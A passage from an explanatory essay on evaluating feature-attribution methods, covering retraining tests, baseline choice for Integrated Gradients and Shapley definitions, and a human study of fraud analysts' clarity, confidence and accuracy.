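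High accuracy in the keep test can also come from the shape of the gaps. For example, an explainer could keep the left half of every picture the model classifies as a cat and the right half of every picture it classifies as a dog. A retrained network could then predict the class from the position of the gap alone. The random control doesn't detect this, because random gaps contain no information about the class. The same leak would lower an explainer's score under ROAR but raise it in the keep test.

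Full retraining also takes a lot of computation, since it requires explanations for the whole training set. Cai and colleagues propose retraining only the last layer of the original network, on 10% of the data. This is about 100 times faster and stays closer to the network being explained. On MNIST, this method gave Integrated Gradients a score of 96.5%, SmoothGrad 74.2% and random 32.9%.

The shortcut lowers the accuracy reached with random pixels, which was 78.6% with full retraining. Most of the network is now frozen and has never seen images with gaps, so part of the problem that retraining was meant to solve returns. The signs of the scores are also a problem again, because removing the lowest-scored pixels first takes out the most negative ones. On ImageNet, removing SmoothGrad's lowest 10% left accuracy at 50.5%, compared with 60.9% for a random 10%.

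Integrated Gradients did well on a ResNet-50 but hardly better than random on Swin-T, an image transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest cancellation as one explanation. In their example, f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), both features get zero, as in the earlier network that checks whether two inputs match. They think averaging over noisy paths solves this, and a version that does so had the best overall score on both networks. But averaging can't remove the zeros in their own example. The output is 0 at both ends, so any method that treats the two features alike and whose scores add up to the change in output must give both features zero.

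### Should the replacement match the explainer?

Some researchers have tried to improve retraining tests by using more realistic replacement values. Cai and colleagues object that an attribution has meaning only relative to its baseline. If an explainer measures each pixel's effect compared with black, a test that fills in removed pixels with an image generator evaluates something the explainer never measured. On this view, the replacement should match the explainer's baseline.

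This is the alignment that Covert and colleagues warn about, and the two positions fit different uses of a test. Matching the test's replacement to the explainer's makes sense for checking whether the explainer has accurately computed the quantity it defines, but it doesn't help someone choose between a black baseline and a blurred one. If all explainers are tested with the same replacement, those that already use it have an advantage. If each is tested with its own, the scores come from different sets of altered images, and a blurred region keeps more information about the label than a black one does.

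This advantage may have affected the results above. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to come first because it is the only one of their three small-scale explainers with an explicit baseline, and the test uses the same baseline to define absence. They treated its win as evidence that the test works. The win may well reflect better explanations, but because the expectation was based on a shared baseline, confirming it can't independently support the test.

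### Eight definitions shown to analysts

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the April 2026 study, includes eight Shapley definitions. Six use the removal rules defined earlier, with two versions of the fixed baseline, one using zeros and the other averages. The seventh takes replacement values from inputs altered to produce a chosen prediction. The eighth, "filtered conditional", uses only background rows whose predictions fall in a chosen range. Despite its name, it doesn't condition on the features kept.

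The datasets cover maternal health, income, card fraud and two kinds of credit. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a tree-based model on each. To produce explanations within milliseconds, they trained a neural network for each definition to output the Shapley values. They checked each network against a slower KernelSHAP computation of the same definition. One measure, recall at 1, is how often the two agree on the most important feature.

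| Definition | Recall at 1 | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Average baseline | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Uniform draws | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Independent draws | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Marginal | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

The study calls the KernelSHAP results "ground truth", but there are eight of them, one for each definition. Recall was 0.90 for the zero baseline and 0.63 for conditional removal, which shows that the zero baseline is easier to approximate but not which definition is right. The approximation errors affect the rest of the study because the participants saw the fast versions. In more than a third of cases, the conditional explanation they saw had a different top feature from its KernelSHAP reference. The study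 attributes the differences between definitions to their meaning rather than to approximation, which is convincing for the zero baseline but less so for the conditional and counterfactual versions.

The deletion column is easy to misread. The study tracks entropy, the model's uncertainty, as features disappear in order of importance:

$$1-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(x^{(k)})-H(x^{(0)})}{H(x^{(d)})-H(x^{(0)})}$$

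Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input without its top k features and H is the entropy. If there are four features, and uncertainty reaches 90% of its final rise after the first removal and 100% after the second, the score is 1 − (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.025. If uncertainty rises only at the last removal, the score is 1 − ¼ = 0.75. Lower is therefore better, which matches the text's description of the zero baseline's 0.11 as the strongest result. A reader could take the arrows under the printed table to mean that higher is better, which would rank the zero baseline last and the counterfactual version first.

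Even in the right direction, the deletion scores are weak evidence. Their standard deviations range from 0.08 to 0.24, while the gap between first and last place is 0.09. The study doesn't state what replaced the removed features, so readers can't tell whether the test favored the zero baseline by also using zeros. Entropy also misses some large effects. If removing a feature changes the predicted risk of fraud from 90% to 10%, the decision reverses but the entropy stays the same.

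### What the analysts did with them

In the human study, 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases. The screen showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short sentences derived from them. The explanations differed only in the definition used to compute the attributions, and some cases had no explanation. Participants decided whether a case was risky, rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

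The results are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means the same odds as with no explanation. For clarity, 1 is the average over all explanations. If an average explanation has a 60% chance of seeming clear, an odds ratio of 1.52 corresponds to a chance of about 70%, and 0.57 to about 46%.

| Definition | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
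| Average baseline | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform draws | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Independent draws | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The zero baseline had the best deletion score and filtered conditional had the best insertion score, but participants found these two the most confusing. Across individual cases, none of the automatic measures predicted greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on few features, which designers often assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence.

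No definition reliably improved accuracy, but conditional, counterfactual and average-baseline explanations made people clearly more confident. The researchers see a danger of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without making better decisions.

The accuracy result doesn't prove that the definition makes no difference. If the draws are independent, the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.81 to 1.74. If people without an explanation were right 80% of the time, that interval would allow for accuracy anywhere from 77% to 87% with one, and a fraud department would care about the difference. Halving the standard error would take about four times as many reviews, or roughly 15,000.

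### Could usefulness settle the choice?

Usefulness is an attractive criterion because it needs no removal rule. If one definition helped people catch more fraud, a bank would have a good reason to use it, whatever the arguments about conditional expectations. But "useful" can mean clear, reassuring or helpful for making correct decisions. In the fraud study, independent draws did best on clarity, conditional removal did best on confidence, and no definition did best on accuracy.

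An explanation's clarity and the confidence it inspires are poor guides to its correctness. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, users rated the modified occlusion maps much higher than the originals for satisfaction, understanding and trust, which shows that people liked the maps, not whether the maps were correct. A map that neatly outlines a cow will probably please people even if the network relied on the grass, which is why Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to take people out of the test.

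Better decisions are a stronger criterion, but the best definition may depend on the purpose, as it did for the loans and the genes. A study of fraud decisions wouldn't show which definition suits an auditor checking whether the model uses a customer's postcode.

An explanation can also improve decisions without being true. If the model is right more often than the analysts, any display that leads them to follow its risk score will make them more accurate, even a chart with random bars. Comparing real explanations with no explanation can't rule this out. A fairer control would show the same screen with attributions taken from a different case. Any advantage of the real explanations would then have to come from their information about the case under review.
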